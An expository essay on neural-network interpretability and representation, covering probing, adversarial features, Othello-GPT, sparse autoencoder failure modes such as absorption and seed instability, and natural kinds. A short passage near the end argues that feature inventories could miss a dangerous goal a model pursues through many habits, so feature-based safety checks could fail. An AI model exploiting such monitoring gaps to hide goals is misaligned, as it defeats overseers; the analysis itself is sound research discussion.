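In these runs, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, accuracy started at 57.7%. It fell by 0.8 points when they removed information about where phrases start and by 1.5 points when they removed information about where phrases end, compared with less than half a point for random removal. So BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly when predicting a hidden word. Elazar and colleagues also raise the possibility that it uses them in earlier layers.

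Harding points out that a nonlinear probe can still recover a property after this kind of removal, and that removing the directions that encode one property can damage information about others that share them. Elazar and colleagues partly checked for such damage by giving BERT the correct labels back and retraining only the final stage. Accuracy recovered for most properties, but only to 73.8% for grammatical links.

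Networks can hold information that was useless during their training on a task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one network, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with any answer. They trained a comparison network on a random sample of the full data of the same size. Probes identified tense correctly 82.79% of the time from the first network and 82.93% from the second. Guessing would be right half the time.

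Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors, which are lists of numbers that earlier training had assigned to words. When the networks started from random vectors, the probes were right only about 63% of the time, but the two networks again differed little. Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network only had to compare the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random, and a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information, which suggests that a network with spare capacity can encode properties that don't help it with its task.

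Interventions can also mislead, because when researchers disable part of a language model, later parts sometimes compensate, by an amount that varies with the input (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*). An unchanged output therefore doesn't prove that the disabled part was unused. This is less of a concern for the phrase boundaries in BERT, because Elazar and colleagues removed them just before the final prediction, when little computation remained that could compensate. Hu and colleagues also note that showing that a part affects the output doesn't establish what it contributes, since several accounts of its role may predict the same effect.

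### Cows, grass and concept proxies

Suppose a detector inside an image network fires on photographs of cows, and later layers use it to produce the label "cow". Suppose also that every cow in the training photographs stood in a pasture. The detector might represent cows, grass, or the blotchy texture of cowhide. Because the three always occur together in training, a probe for one will also work for the others, and an intervention that erases one will erase them all.

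A detector that fires at photographs of cows in pastures may be responding to the cow, the grass or the texture of the hide, and new photographs can separate these. A cow on a beach has the hide but no grass, an empty pasture has only the grass, and a cowhide rug has only the texture. If the detector fires at the empty pasture and not at the cow on the beach, then grass sets it off. That still doesn't settle what the detector represents, because it could represent grass and have been right both times, or represent cows and have been wrong both times.

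The glaring pixel raises the same problem. The left-column neuron fires whenever the total of the left column exceeds that of the right by more than 1. This is true of (2, 0, 0, 0), so if that condition is the neuron's content, its firing is correct. The network misattributed a property to the image only if the neuron's content is "the left column is bright".

Theories of content offer ways to settle such cases. Williams and colleagues describe a family of theories based on a match between the structure of a network's activity and the structure of something outside it. Harding's main example is a theory by Nicholas Shea, which is based instead on the correlation that helps explain how a system performs a task it has learned. On Shea's theory, there is a good case that the detector represents cows if training rewarded the network for labelling cows, since responding to grass helped only because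 cows were standing on it. The theory is less helpful for hidden features with no label of their own. Harding accepts that if nobody can change the information the activations carry about one property without changing the information they carry about another, it may be indeterminate which of the two they represent.

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) gives a way to describe the detector without deciding whether it is a concept. A functional concept proxy plays the same causal roles as a concept in a given set of tasks, but not in some task outside that set. The detector is a proxy for the concept of a cow in photographs of pastures, but it doesn't play that concept's causal roles when the cow is on a beach.

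Boge's evidence includes a network that generates pictures of scenes. Bau and colleagues (2018) found neurons in it that were active where trees appeared, and the pictures contained fewer trees as they set more of these neurons to zero. Other neurons produced greyish-violet smudges in bedrooms, and switching them off improved the pictures. Boge concludes that the network had learned which pixels tend to occur together, because a person who understood what a bedroom is would not connect beds with smudges.

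Some proxies track properties that scientists recognise. Iten and colleagues trained a network to predict a pendulum's position from its earlier positions, and gave its narrowest layer three neurons. One neuron's activation followed the damping, another's followed the spring constant in the equation of motion, and the third was barely active. Nobody had given the network either quantity. The researchers could identify them because they already knew what to compare the activations with. Boge worries about cases where researchers don't know this, and a network succeeds by using a property that no person has a concept of. He calls this the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer.

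The definition of a proxy is very permissive. Boge grants that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for the concept of a person, but adds that deep networks differ in that they develop proxies themselves. Whether something counts as a proxy also depends on which tasks the interpreter includes. Most people's concepts would probably fail in some task too, if the set of tasks were wide enough.

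### Patterns that people can't see

The best-known candidates for properties that humans have no concept for come from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people see no difference but a network gets them wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks make these errors because they rely on patterns that predict the label but that people can't perceive. The paper's "features" are numbers computed from an image, so they are properties of images rather than parts of a network.

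"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines when a pattern in an image is useful and when it is robust. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let f(x) be the pattern's strength in image x, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The pattern is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even when an adversary slightly changes each image to make y · f(x) as low as possible.

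For example, suppose f matches the label in 80% of images and has the opposite sign in the other 20%. The average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the pattern is useful. If an invisible change can shift f by at most 0.1, the average is still 0.5 in the worst case, and the pattern is robust. If the change can shift f by 2, the average can fall to −1.4, and the pattern then points to the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favor robust patterns.

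To find out whether non-robust patterns are enough for classification, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For example, they took a photograph of a dog, chose another class, "cat", altered the image imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat", and stored it under that label. They then trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

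On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time when the false labels were chosen at random, compared with 10% for guessing and about 95% for ordinary training. It was still right 43.7% of the time in a harder version, where every image of a given class received the same false label, so that a classifier that learned the visible shapes would label dogs as cats in the test.

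The classifier must have learned something from the alterations that also holds for ordinary photographs, but it is less clear what. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), whose argument Boge summarises, divides predictive patterns that people can't understand into artefacts and patterns that really are in the data but only non-human processing can detect. Buckner connects this problem with Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but we expect only "green" to apply to emeralds examined after that date.

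Later studies complicate both options. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) trained a classifier on images in which only non-robust patterns were useful, then tested it on images in which only robust ones were. The classifier did well above chance, so the two kinds of pattern must overlap, and the non-robust ones may be easier to interpret than they seem. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that non-robust patterns were of little use to networks trained by other methods, such as learning from unlabeled images, while robust patterns carried over well. This suggests that non-robust patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

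*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged that the second kind could exist, citing adversarial examples that Nakkiran built without using non-robust patterns.

The result on unaltered photographs is strong evidence that at least some of these patterns exist in photographs. The patterns may not be features of the animals, though, because a trace of how people usually light or compress pictures of cats would produce the same result. Whether an attribution is correct also depends on which property is attributed. When a classifier labels an altered photograph of a dog "cat", it may correctly attribute to the image an invisible pattern that it now has, while wrongly classifying the animal as a cat.

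### Mine, yours, black and white

In Othello the rules fix which properties each position has, so the question of content is easier to pin down. Li and colleagues needed nonlinear probes to read black and white discs well from Othello-GPT, while linear probes were enough for Nanda and colleagues' "mine" and "yours". Some arithmetic shows how both can be true. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

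c = m × t

Suppose the activations hold m and t along separate directions. A linear probe can compute only a weighted sum, am + bt + k. The disc is black when m and t are equal (both 1 or both −1) and white when they differ. The sums average k over the two black cases and also over the two white cases, so no threshold can separate black from white. A small nonlinear probe can compute the product mt, so the colour is available after one more step of computation.

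Researchers can test whether a network represents discs as "mine" and "yours" or as "black" and "white" by comparing positions where different players are to move. Information alone can't settle this, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two pairs. Editing a single position can't either, because changing a disc from "mine" to "yours" also changes its colour. Suppose a researcher finds a direction that marks a disc as "mine" when black is to move, and then pushes the activations along it when white is to move. The predicted moves should change as though the disc were white if the direction stands for "mine", and as though it were black if the direction stands for "black". Nanda and colleagues edited boards by shifting activations along the "mine" and "yours" directions they had found, and the predictions changed to match.

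The rules of the game may explain why training would favour these predicates. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc belonging to the player. With "mine" and "yours", one rule covers both players, whereas "black" and "white" require a rule for each. The network was trained only to predict the next move, so it never had to report a disc's colour.

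The 2026 experiments with tensor product probes test more closely how the network uses the board. They check for particular new moves, not only for worse predictions, so they come close to meeting Harding's requirement that the output change in an expected way.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fitted a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the squares, to each neuron's activation. A compact tree accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. Disabling the neurons tied to a particular pattern of discs harmed predictions of moves along that pattern roughly five to ten times as much as predictions for control patterns. More than half of the layer's neurons had no compact tree that fit this well, so the rules cover only part of what the layer does.

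"Mine" is still a human interpretation. "The same colour as the side to move" describes the same discs, as does "placed or last flipped an even number of turns ago", except for the four starting discs and games in which a player has to pass. The last description refers to turns rather than ownership, and the network receives only a list of moves. The experiments provide evidence about Othello-GPT's ideology, in Quine's sense, but don't show whether its success requires there to be discs on a board or only regularities in lists of moves.

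## Whether a network has one definite set of categories

Researchers knew from the rules of Othello which properties to look for in Othello-GPT, and could train a probe for each. No such list exists for a language model, so researchers have to derive its categories from the activations. The resulting inventory will describe the network only if the activations divide into features in just one way.

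### More features than dimensions

Most attempts start from the linear representation hypothesis, the view that a network represents properties as directions and that a layer's activations are a weighted sum of them. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write this as

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Each v is a direction of length 1 that stands for a property such as "red". Each a is the strength of that property in the current input, and is usually zero. The network's categories would then be its list of v's.

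If the directions are at right angles to each other, the inner product of h with v, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, gives a strength exactly. But a layer with n numbers can have at most n directions at right angles, and a language model presumably distinguishes far more properties than that. The proposed solution is superposition, in which the layer uses more than n directions, most of them nearly at right angles, that interfere with each other slightly.

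A layer with two numbers can hold three features this way if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first property is present, h = (1, 0), and the three inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative numbers with zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When the first two properties are present, the result is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right features are active but at half strength. When all three are present, the directions cancel out, h = (0, 0), and the information is lost. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few properties are present at once. It works much better in large layers, because two random directions in a layer of 1,000 numbers typically have an inner product of only about 0.03.

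Superposition would also explain why examining Claude 3 Sonnet neuron by neuron missed most of the features in Templeton and colleagues' dictionary. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must help represent several features.

### The sparse autoencoder's objective

The usual tool for finding the directions is a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns the activations h into a long list z, with one number for each dictionary entry, and its decoder turns z back into an estimate ĥ:

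z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions, and f keeps the numbers in z from being negative. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the quantity that training minimises as

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z) + αL_aux

The term ‖h − ĥ‖² is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the real activations and the estimate. S(z) is a penalty for using many entries, in the simplest case the sum of the numbers in z, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Training could lower this penalty without changing the estimate by doubling the length of every direction and halving every number in z, so designers fix each direction's length at 1. Some designs add L_aux, which revives entries that have stopped being active by training them to reconstruct the error the other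 entries leave. The popular TopK design drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest numbers in z.

None of these terms depends on what the entries mean or on what later layers do with h. We can treat the entries as the network's own categories only if we assume that the network uses the features that give the sparsest accurate description of its activations.

### Remixing

Accurate reconstruction alone can't support that assumption. Suppose an encoder E and a decoder D reconstruct every activation perfectly, so that D(E(h)) = h. Take any operation M on the list z that another operation, M⁻¹, can undo. Now build a new encoder that applies E and then M, and a new decoder that applies M⁻¹ and then D:

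D(M⁻¹(M(E(h)))) = D(E(h)) = h

The new pair reconstructs every input as well as the old one did, but its list has different entries. If z held r for "red" and s for "square", M could turn them into r + s and r − s. The decoder can recover r by adding the new numbers and halving, and s by subtracting and halving. The same activations therefore fit both an inventory of "red" and "square" and an inventory of two mixtures of them, and collecting more activations wouldn't help choose between them.

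Joshi and colleagues cite proofs of a more general result, that no method can recover the variables behind a set of data from the data alone without some additional structure. Causal representation learning looks for that structure in data gathered under interventions, among other places. The sparsity penalty is additional structure, and it rules out many remixings. For example, the mixture r − s can be negative, but a number in z can't. It remains doubtful whether the inventory with the lowest penalty is the one the network uses.

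### When the sparsest inventory is the wrong one

Suppose each input to a network shows one object, which is either red or blue and either a square or a circle. The network represents the object as the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. The four vectors, for red, blue, square and circle, have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The network represents a red square as h = red + square. By construction, its categories are two colours and two shapes.

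A dictionary with those four entries reconstructs a red square from "red" and "square", each with a weight of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A second dictionary could instead have the entries "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle". By Pythagoras, red + square has length √2, or about 1.41. Since directions must have length 1, the entry for "red square" is (red + square)/1.41. A weight of 1.41 on this entry alone reconstructs the red square exactly, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41.

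An ordinary encoder can do the necessary sorting. For the "red square" entry, it takes the inner product of h with twice the entry's direction and subtracts 1.41. The result is 1.41 for a red square and 0 for a red circle or a blue square. For a blue circle the result is negative, and f turns it into 0.

An autoencoder that minimised this loss would therefore find four kinds of object and no colours or shapes. Anyone who trusted it would credit the network with the wrong ideology, in Quine's sense, and miss that the network represents something common to red squares and red circles. Leask and colleagues use a version with three colours and three shapes, where the true dictionary needs six entries and the composite one needs nine. A small autoencoder may then find the true dictionary while a larger one finds the composites. TopK doesn't solve the problem, because with k = 1 only the composites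 can reconstruct the objects, and with k = 2 both dictionaries do so perfectly, so the objective doesn't favour either.

### Splitting and absorption

Researchers had already noticed something similar in real language models, called feature splitting, in which one entry in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues mention an entry for base64, a way of encoding data as a string of characters. In a larger dictionary, it split into separate entries for letters, digits and encoded text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one entry for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a small l, and they note that either separate entries or a single one for both could be useful.

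Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues searched a public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's language model Gemma 2 2B for entries that track a word's first letter. One entry seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines how often the entry is right when active with the share of S-words that activate it, was 0.81 out of 1. But it was inactive for "short", a word the model can spell, and an entry specific to "short" was active instead.

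The "short" entry's direction had a component along "starts with S" about a fifth as large as the main entry's, but the "short" entry was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much. Switching it off hurt the model's answer far more than switching off any other entry. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the entry's direction, switching the entry off no longer had a significant effect.

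As with the red square, one entry for both properties can replace two and lower the penalty, because the word "short" always starts with S. To check that this was the cause, Chanin and colleagues made artificial activations from four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. An autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the entry for the general feature became active only if the narrower feature was absent, and the entry for the narrower feature pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss in this case.

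Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, hundreds in all, and more of it in the wider and sparser ones. Their tests covered only first letters, which is a narrow basis for a general claim. However, the mechanism requires only a general property and a narrower one that implies it, and such pairs are common in ordinary categories. Every greyhound is a dog, for example, and every dog is an animal. Someone who labels the entry "starts with S" may be naming a category that the network really has, but the entry tracks something closer to "starts with S and isn't 'short'", which is nearly as odd as "grue". They warn that such gaps would matter greatly in an entry meant to detect bias or deception.

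### The search for canonical units

Leask and colleagues examined whether a large enough dictionary would find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (its units don't break down into smaller ones). They trained dictionaries with between 768 and 98,304 entries on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some duplicated existing entries and made the reconstruction of the network's activations worse. Others improved it, which showed that the smaller dictionary had been incomplete.

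For example, the dictionary with 1,536 entries had one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary with 768 had no similar entry. The smaller dictionary's error was 2.703 on text where the larger dictionary's "make sure" entry was inactive and 3.292 where it was active, a rise of 0.589. The larger dictionary's error rose by only 0.293.

To test whether entries are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. It had 2,304 entries and used an average of about four to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein was rebuilt from entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words starting with a capital E. A language model then received descriptions of the parts and had to choose the matching whole from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

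These parts explained only 55.47% of the variation in the directions, so the dictionary's entries contain a good deal that their parts don't. Sparsity also shaped the second autoencoder, so we have no better reason to call its entries atomic. And a composite can be a genuine unit if, say, a later layer responds to Einstein but not to German scientists in general. Even so, enlarging a dictionary seems to both fill gaps and add composites, so no size is clearly right. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a size to suit the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

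### Same data, different dictionaries

Dictionaries of the same size also vary with the seed, a setting that determines the random numbers training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed. For one part of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 entries shared just 30% of their features.

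Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, followed individual features across 96 TopK autoencoders, all trained on one layer of GPT-2 and each with 16,384 entries. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if some direction there had an inner product of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The proportions depended on the type of autoencoder:

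| Type | Entries active at once | Variation explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of z | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained at several values of k) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each entry) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The simple penalty gives the most repeatable dictionaries but also the least accurate ones. A repeatable dictionary can still be wrong, since Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in autoencoders with this penalty. In the coloured shapes example, every run could produce the same composites. Longer training doesn't make TopK fully repeatable. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

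Unstable features have less effect on the network's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often, but removing the stable features still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more. Unstable features also tend to track the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

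The unstable features differ from run to run, but the subspace they span in one run also fits the unstable features of other runs well. A subspace is the set of points that can be reached by combining certain directions, like a plane within ordinary space. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs divide the same region along different axes. They tested this on artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in a single plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

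This is a limited form of remixing, because training finds the same plane each time. Many sets of axes describe that plane about equally well, and the seed affects which set training finds. It is less certain how far this explains the unstable features in GPT-2. Those features effectively occupy 59% to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, or more than 450, and two regions of that size would overlap considerably by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

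Two features with similar directions may also affect a network's output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares the effects of matched features on the output of DINOv2, an image network. The share of matched pairs with the same effect is higher at layer 11 than at layer 6, so similar directions are a less reliable guide to similar effects at layer 6.

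### Readable features in random networks

Researchers often trust an autoencoder feature because its activations fit a simple description. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether that trust is justified. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, another language model wrote a description and then used it to judge which words had activated the feature.

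Trained and random networks often had similar scores, particularly in the larger models. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where each word received a new random input vector every time it appeared.

The random networks had learned no categories, so their readable features probably came from the text. The word "small" is fairly rare and, outside the control, always enters the network as the same vector. Random layers may pass this pattern on or sharpen it. Heap and colleagues found some support for both possibilities in small artificial examples, but they leave the explanation open.

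They did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. Features from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, however deep the layer. In trained networks, features in deeper layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these still fitted their descriptions well. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their stability experiment on a random GPT-2, the share of stable features also fell sharply. A readable description is therefore weak evidence that training produced a category. The evidence is stronger if the feature covers many different words and reappears with other seeds.

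### Loops and curves

A direction suits a property that varies only in degree. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a 2026 overview from a company that studies how networks work internally, collects cases that don't fit this pattern. In language models, days of the week and months form loops, and years lie along a curve. In image models, colours lie on surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness.

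Suppose the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. January is then 0.52 from December and 2 from July, and moving forward three months is always a quarter turn. If the months instead lay in order along a single direction, December would be eleven steps from January. The circle needs two dimensions, but no pair of axes is uniquely correct, because we can rotate the axes by any angle and still describe the same circle.

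The sparsity penalty does favour one answer here, but that answer is poor because it treats the months as twelve separate categories and omits the fact that they form a cycle. With one entry for each month, the penalty is 1 for every month. With entries along two fixed axes (and their opposites, since z can't be negative), the penalty for a month can be as high as 1.37.

Goodfire found a similar result in a language model, where words lie along a curve according to how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder needed 23 entries to reconstruct the curve. Some of their automatic labels refer to words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation" and the boundaries between HTML tags, and none mentions rhyme.

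An intervention gives better evidence that such curves matter to the network. Goodfire trained a small network to predict the next image of a simulated car in a valley, and found that the activations for the car's different positions lay along a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along this curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved the activations in a straight line between positions, the image became garbled or the car jumped to a different place. The network therefore appears to represent position, which is a single number, along a curve rather than as a direction. It helped that the researchers already knew to look for position, because people studying a language model rarely know in advance what to look for.

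### Which object is red

When a scene contains two objects, a sum of features doesn't record which features belong to which object. This is known as the binding problem. For a red square and a blue circle, the sum is red + square + blue + circle. For a blue square and a red circle, it is the same four vectors in a different order, so h is identical. We can tell from h that something is red and something is square, but not whether the square is red. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck.

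It bears directly on ontology in Quine's sense. "Something is red and something is square" is true of both scenes, but "Something is both red and square" is true only of the first. Expressing the second sentence requires a variable that links the two properties to one thing, and a plain sum of features contains nothing that plays this role. A network that coded scenes this way could have an ideology of colours and shapes without representing any objects that have them.

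Networks may well have ways around this. Wattenberg and Viégas review several, including one that gives each object its own matrix:

r = Ax + By

Here x describes the first object and y the second, so redness gives a different vector for each object. An autoencoder would find two directions for red, A·red and B·red, but an interpreter would have no sign that they stand for the same property. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates "echo" features. They add that echoes could explain why the best direction for predicting a behaviour is sometimes not the best one for changing it, since editing one copy leaves the others in place.

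A network could also link items with tags. Feng and Steinhardt found evidence in 2023 that language models do this for two items in a text by giving them similar vectors in a special subspace. If the tags are arbitrary and different for every text, no fixed dictionary entry would correspond to them. In a third proposal, the network multiplies every number in x by every number in y, which allows up to m² combinations of m features. Many combinations would be too rare for an autoencoder to find. Evidence that real networks use this method is mixed, and a study of the image model CLIP found little sign of it.

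Wattenberg and Viégas stress that much of this is conjecture, but the binding problem makes it harder to dismiss composite entries. The penalty produced "red square" in the network that was shown one object at a time, whereas a network that has to keep two objects apart might use a direction for "red square" to do so. Since the autoencoder's objective is the same in both cases, an experimenter would have to examine whether later layers respond to the combination itself or to colour and shape separately to tell them apart.

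### The strong feature hypothesis

The hope of a complete inventory depends on the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a network's entire computation consists of operations on directions, each with a single meaning that people can understand. There is good evidence, including the Othello experiments, for the weaker claim that networks represent some properties as directions. Lewis Smith has argued that the strong version could be wrong.

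One difficulty is deciding what counts as a single meaning. "Dog" and "greyhound" both seem like simple concepts, and it is unclear whether an ideal inventory would contain one, the other or both. A large enough dictionary could hold a separate entry for every input in its training data. It would be perfectly sparse and accurate, but it would not show what the inputs have in common.

Some features may also have no meaning apart from their role in the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which may correspond to nothing in the program's input or output. If networks contain similar internal variables, researchers who label features by looking at the inputs that activate them will probably mislabel these variables.

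The most serious objection is that a system can behave as if it knew something without storing it in any one place. A chess program may choose a move because it scored best in a search through thousands of continuations. The program explicitly represents the board and the chosen move, but perhaps not the reason the move is good. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of representation tacit and argued that some of it is unavoidable. If applying a rule always required consulting another stored rule, the process would never end.

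If that is correct, a complete list of a model's features could still leave out a goal the model pursues, because the model might pursue it through many separate habits, none of which is a feature for that goal. Some researchers have hoped to make models safe by listing all their features and checking for dangerous ones, but this check would miss a dangerous goal of that kind.

A defender can reply that a chess search takes many steps, while a language model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. This makes an elaborate hidden search within a single pass less likely. The argument is weaker for models that write out long chains of reasoning, because a search can extend over thousands of passes.

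Another reply is to count loops, curves and tags as features too. That covers the months of the year, but if any structure can count as a feature, the hypothesis no longer predicts much. The strict version, on which every feature is a direction, is easier to test, and the curve for the car's position is evidence against it. A defender might instead drop the requirement that people can understand the features. The hypothesis might then be true, but people might not be able to read the resulting inventory, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would distinguish incomprehensible features from the wrong choice of unit.

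Even a network that used only directions might not have a single set of categories. Suppose one part of a later layer responds to "red" and another part responds to "red square". An intervention could show that the network uses both. But the activation h equals red + square and also equals 1.41 times the "red square" direction, so a set that included all three at full strength would count everything twice. The layer as a whole would therefore have no definite set of categories, even though each part of the network would have one.

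Sparse autoencoders can still be useful. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating their features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a full list of what the model uses. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis, because a subspace or an algorithm may stay the same across networks or training runs even when individual features differ. The evidence favours this approach. It supports attributing many particular features, and perhaps some shared subspaces, to GPT-2, but not treating any one dictionary as the list of its categories.

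## Whether learned categories match divisions in the world

Even when experiments show that a network has a feature and uses it, the things that activate the feature may have little else in common. A natural kind, unlike "things that fit in a suitcase", is a grouping that reflects a division in the world and not only our interests. Gold is the usual example. Every gold atom has 79 protons, which explains why all pure samples melt at the same temperature and resist rust.

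In a network trained on animal photographs, the activations for dolphins might be close to those for sharks and far from those for cows. A biologist groups dolphins with cows, because both are mammals, and sharks with other fish. Whether the network has made a mistake depends on how we think categories relate to the world.

### Four views of the dolphin

A realist about natural kinds holds that the biologist has found a real division and the network has missed it. The best argument for realism is that natural kinds let us predict properties nobody used to define them. If we learn that dolphins are mammals, we can expect them to have lungs, warm blood, milk and three small bones in each middle ear. Common descent explains why these properties go together, which would otherwise be a coincidence. The network's group supports fewer predictions, but it supports some, because fast swimming favours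 a streamlined body in any animal. A realist might therefore accept a kind based on way of life as well as one based on descent.

Structural realists hold that science discovers relations in nature, but not what the related things are in themselves. Their best argument, which the philosopher John Worrall made in 1989, is that mathematical structure has often survived when scientists abandoned the objects it was supposed to describe. Similarly, Linnaeus classed whales and dolphins as mammals in 1758, a century before Darwin, and biologists kept that grouping while completely changing their view of what a species is. On this view, we could hope at most to learn relations from a trained network, such as which animals are more alike.

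Others think that people or their tools impose the structure, a view that Culcu calls structural idealism. In a network, the structure would come from the architecture, the data and the training. The best argument for this view is that changing these changes the groups. A network trained on photographs labelled by habitat will learn to group dolphins with sharks, while one trained on the same photographs labelled by zoological class will learn to group them with cows. The remixing argument, that the same activations fit many inventories of features, also supports this view.

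Dennett's notion of a real pattern offers a compromise. On his view, a category is real if it is useful for prediction, even if no single mechanism corresponds to it. Beliefs are a typical example. Most people believe that the moon isn't made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so probably no particular state in their heads corresponds to that belief, but we still predict people's behaviour from what they believe. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) applies this idea to language models, arguing that the categories of linguistic theory can be real even if no circuit in a brain or a network implements them exactly. By the same standard, "mammal" and "fast swimmer" would both be real patterns.

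Nefdt and Ladyman object that Futrell and Mahowald get Dennett's account of real patterns backwards. A standard example of real patterns is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules and produce complex shapes. Futrell and Mahowald see language differently, as messy underlying processes described by a tidy theory. They answer the objection by saying that beliefs are also a tidy description of something messy, which seems right.

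A more awkward problem is that a category's predictive value depends on the data. *Machine learning and essentialism* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2022) describes a system that learned to recognise horses from a copyright watermark on the photographs. The watermark predicted horses in that collection, but it would not help to recognise horses in a field. Anyone who uses Dennett's test therefore has to say which predictions count, and a realist will suspect that the answer depends on natural kinds.

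### Essences, labels and clusters

Researchers in pattern recognition have had a version of this dispute, about essential properties, which are properties a thing must have. Pelillo wrote in 2013 that the goal of a pattern recognition algorithm is to discern "the essences of a category". Duin argued in 2015 that most applications have no known, small set of essential features.

Šekrst and Skansi think we can't learn anything about nature from either view. When people train a network to tell dogs from wolves, they supply both categories through the labels, and the algorithm only learns which pixels go with which label, so its success doesn't show that the division exists in nature.

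People's sense of which traits are essential isn't a reliable guide either. In experiments by the psychologist Susan Gelman, preschool children typically said that a kangaroo raised by goats would still hop well and have a pouch. But five-year-olds wrongly said that a child switched at birth would speak the language of its birth parents.

The argument about labels works for the labels themselves. Šekrst and Skansi extend it to unsupervised learning, where an algorithm receives no labels, arguing that people still interpret the resulting clusters. This extension is less convincing, because naming a cluster doesn't determine which animals are in it. People do influence that in other ways, such as by choosing the photographs and the measure of distance.

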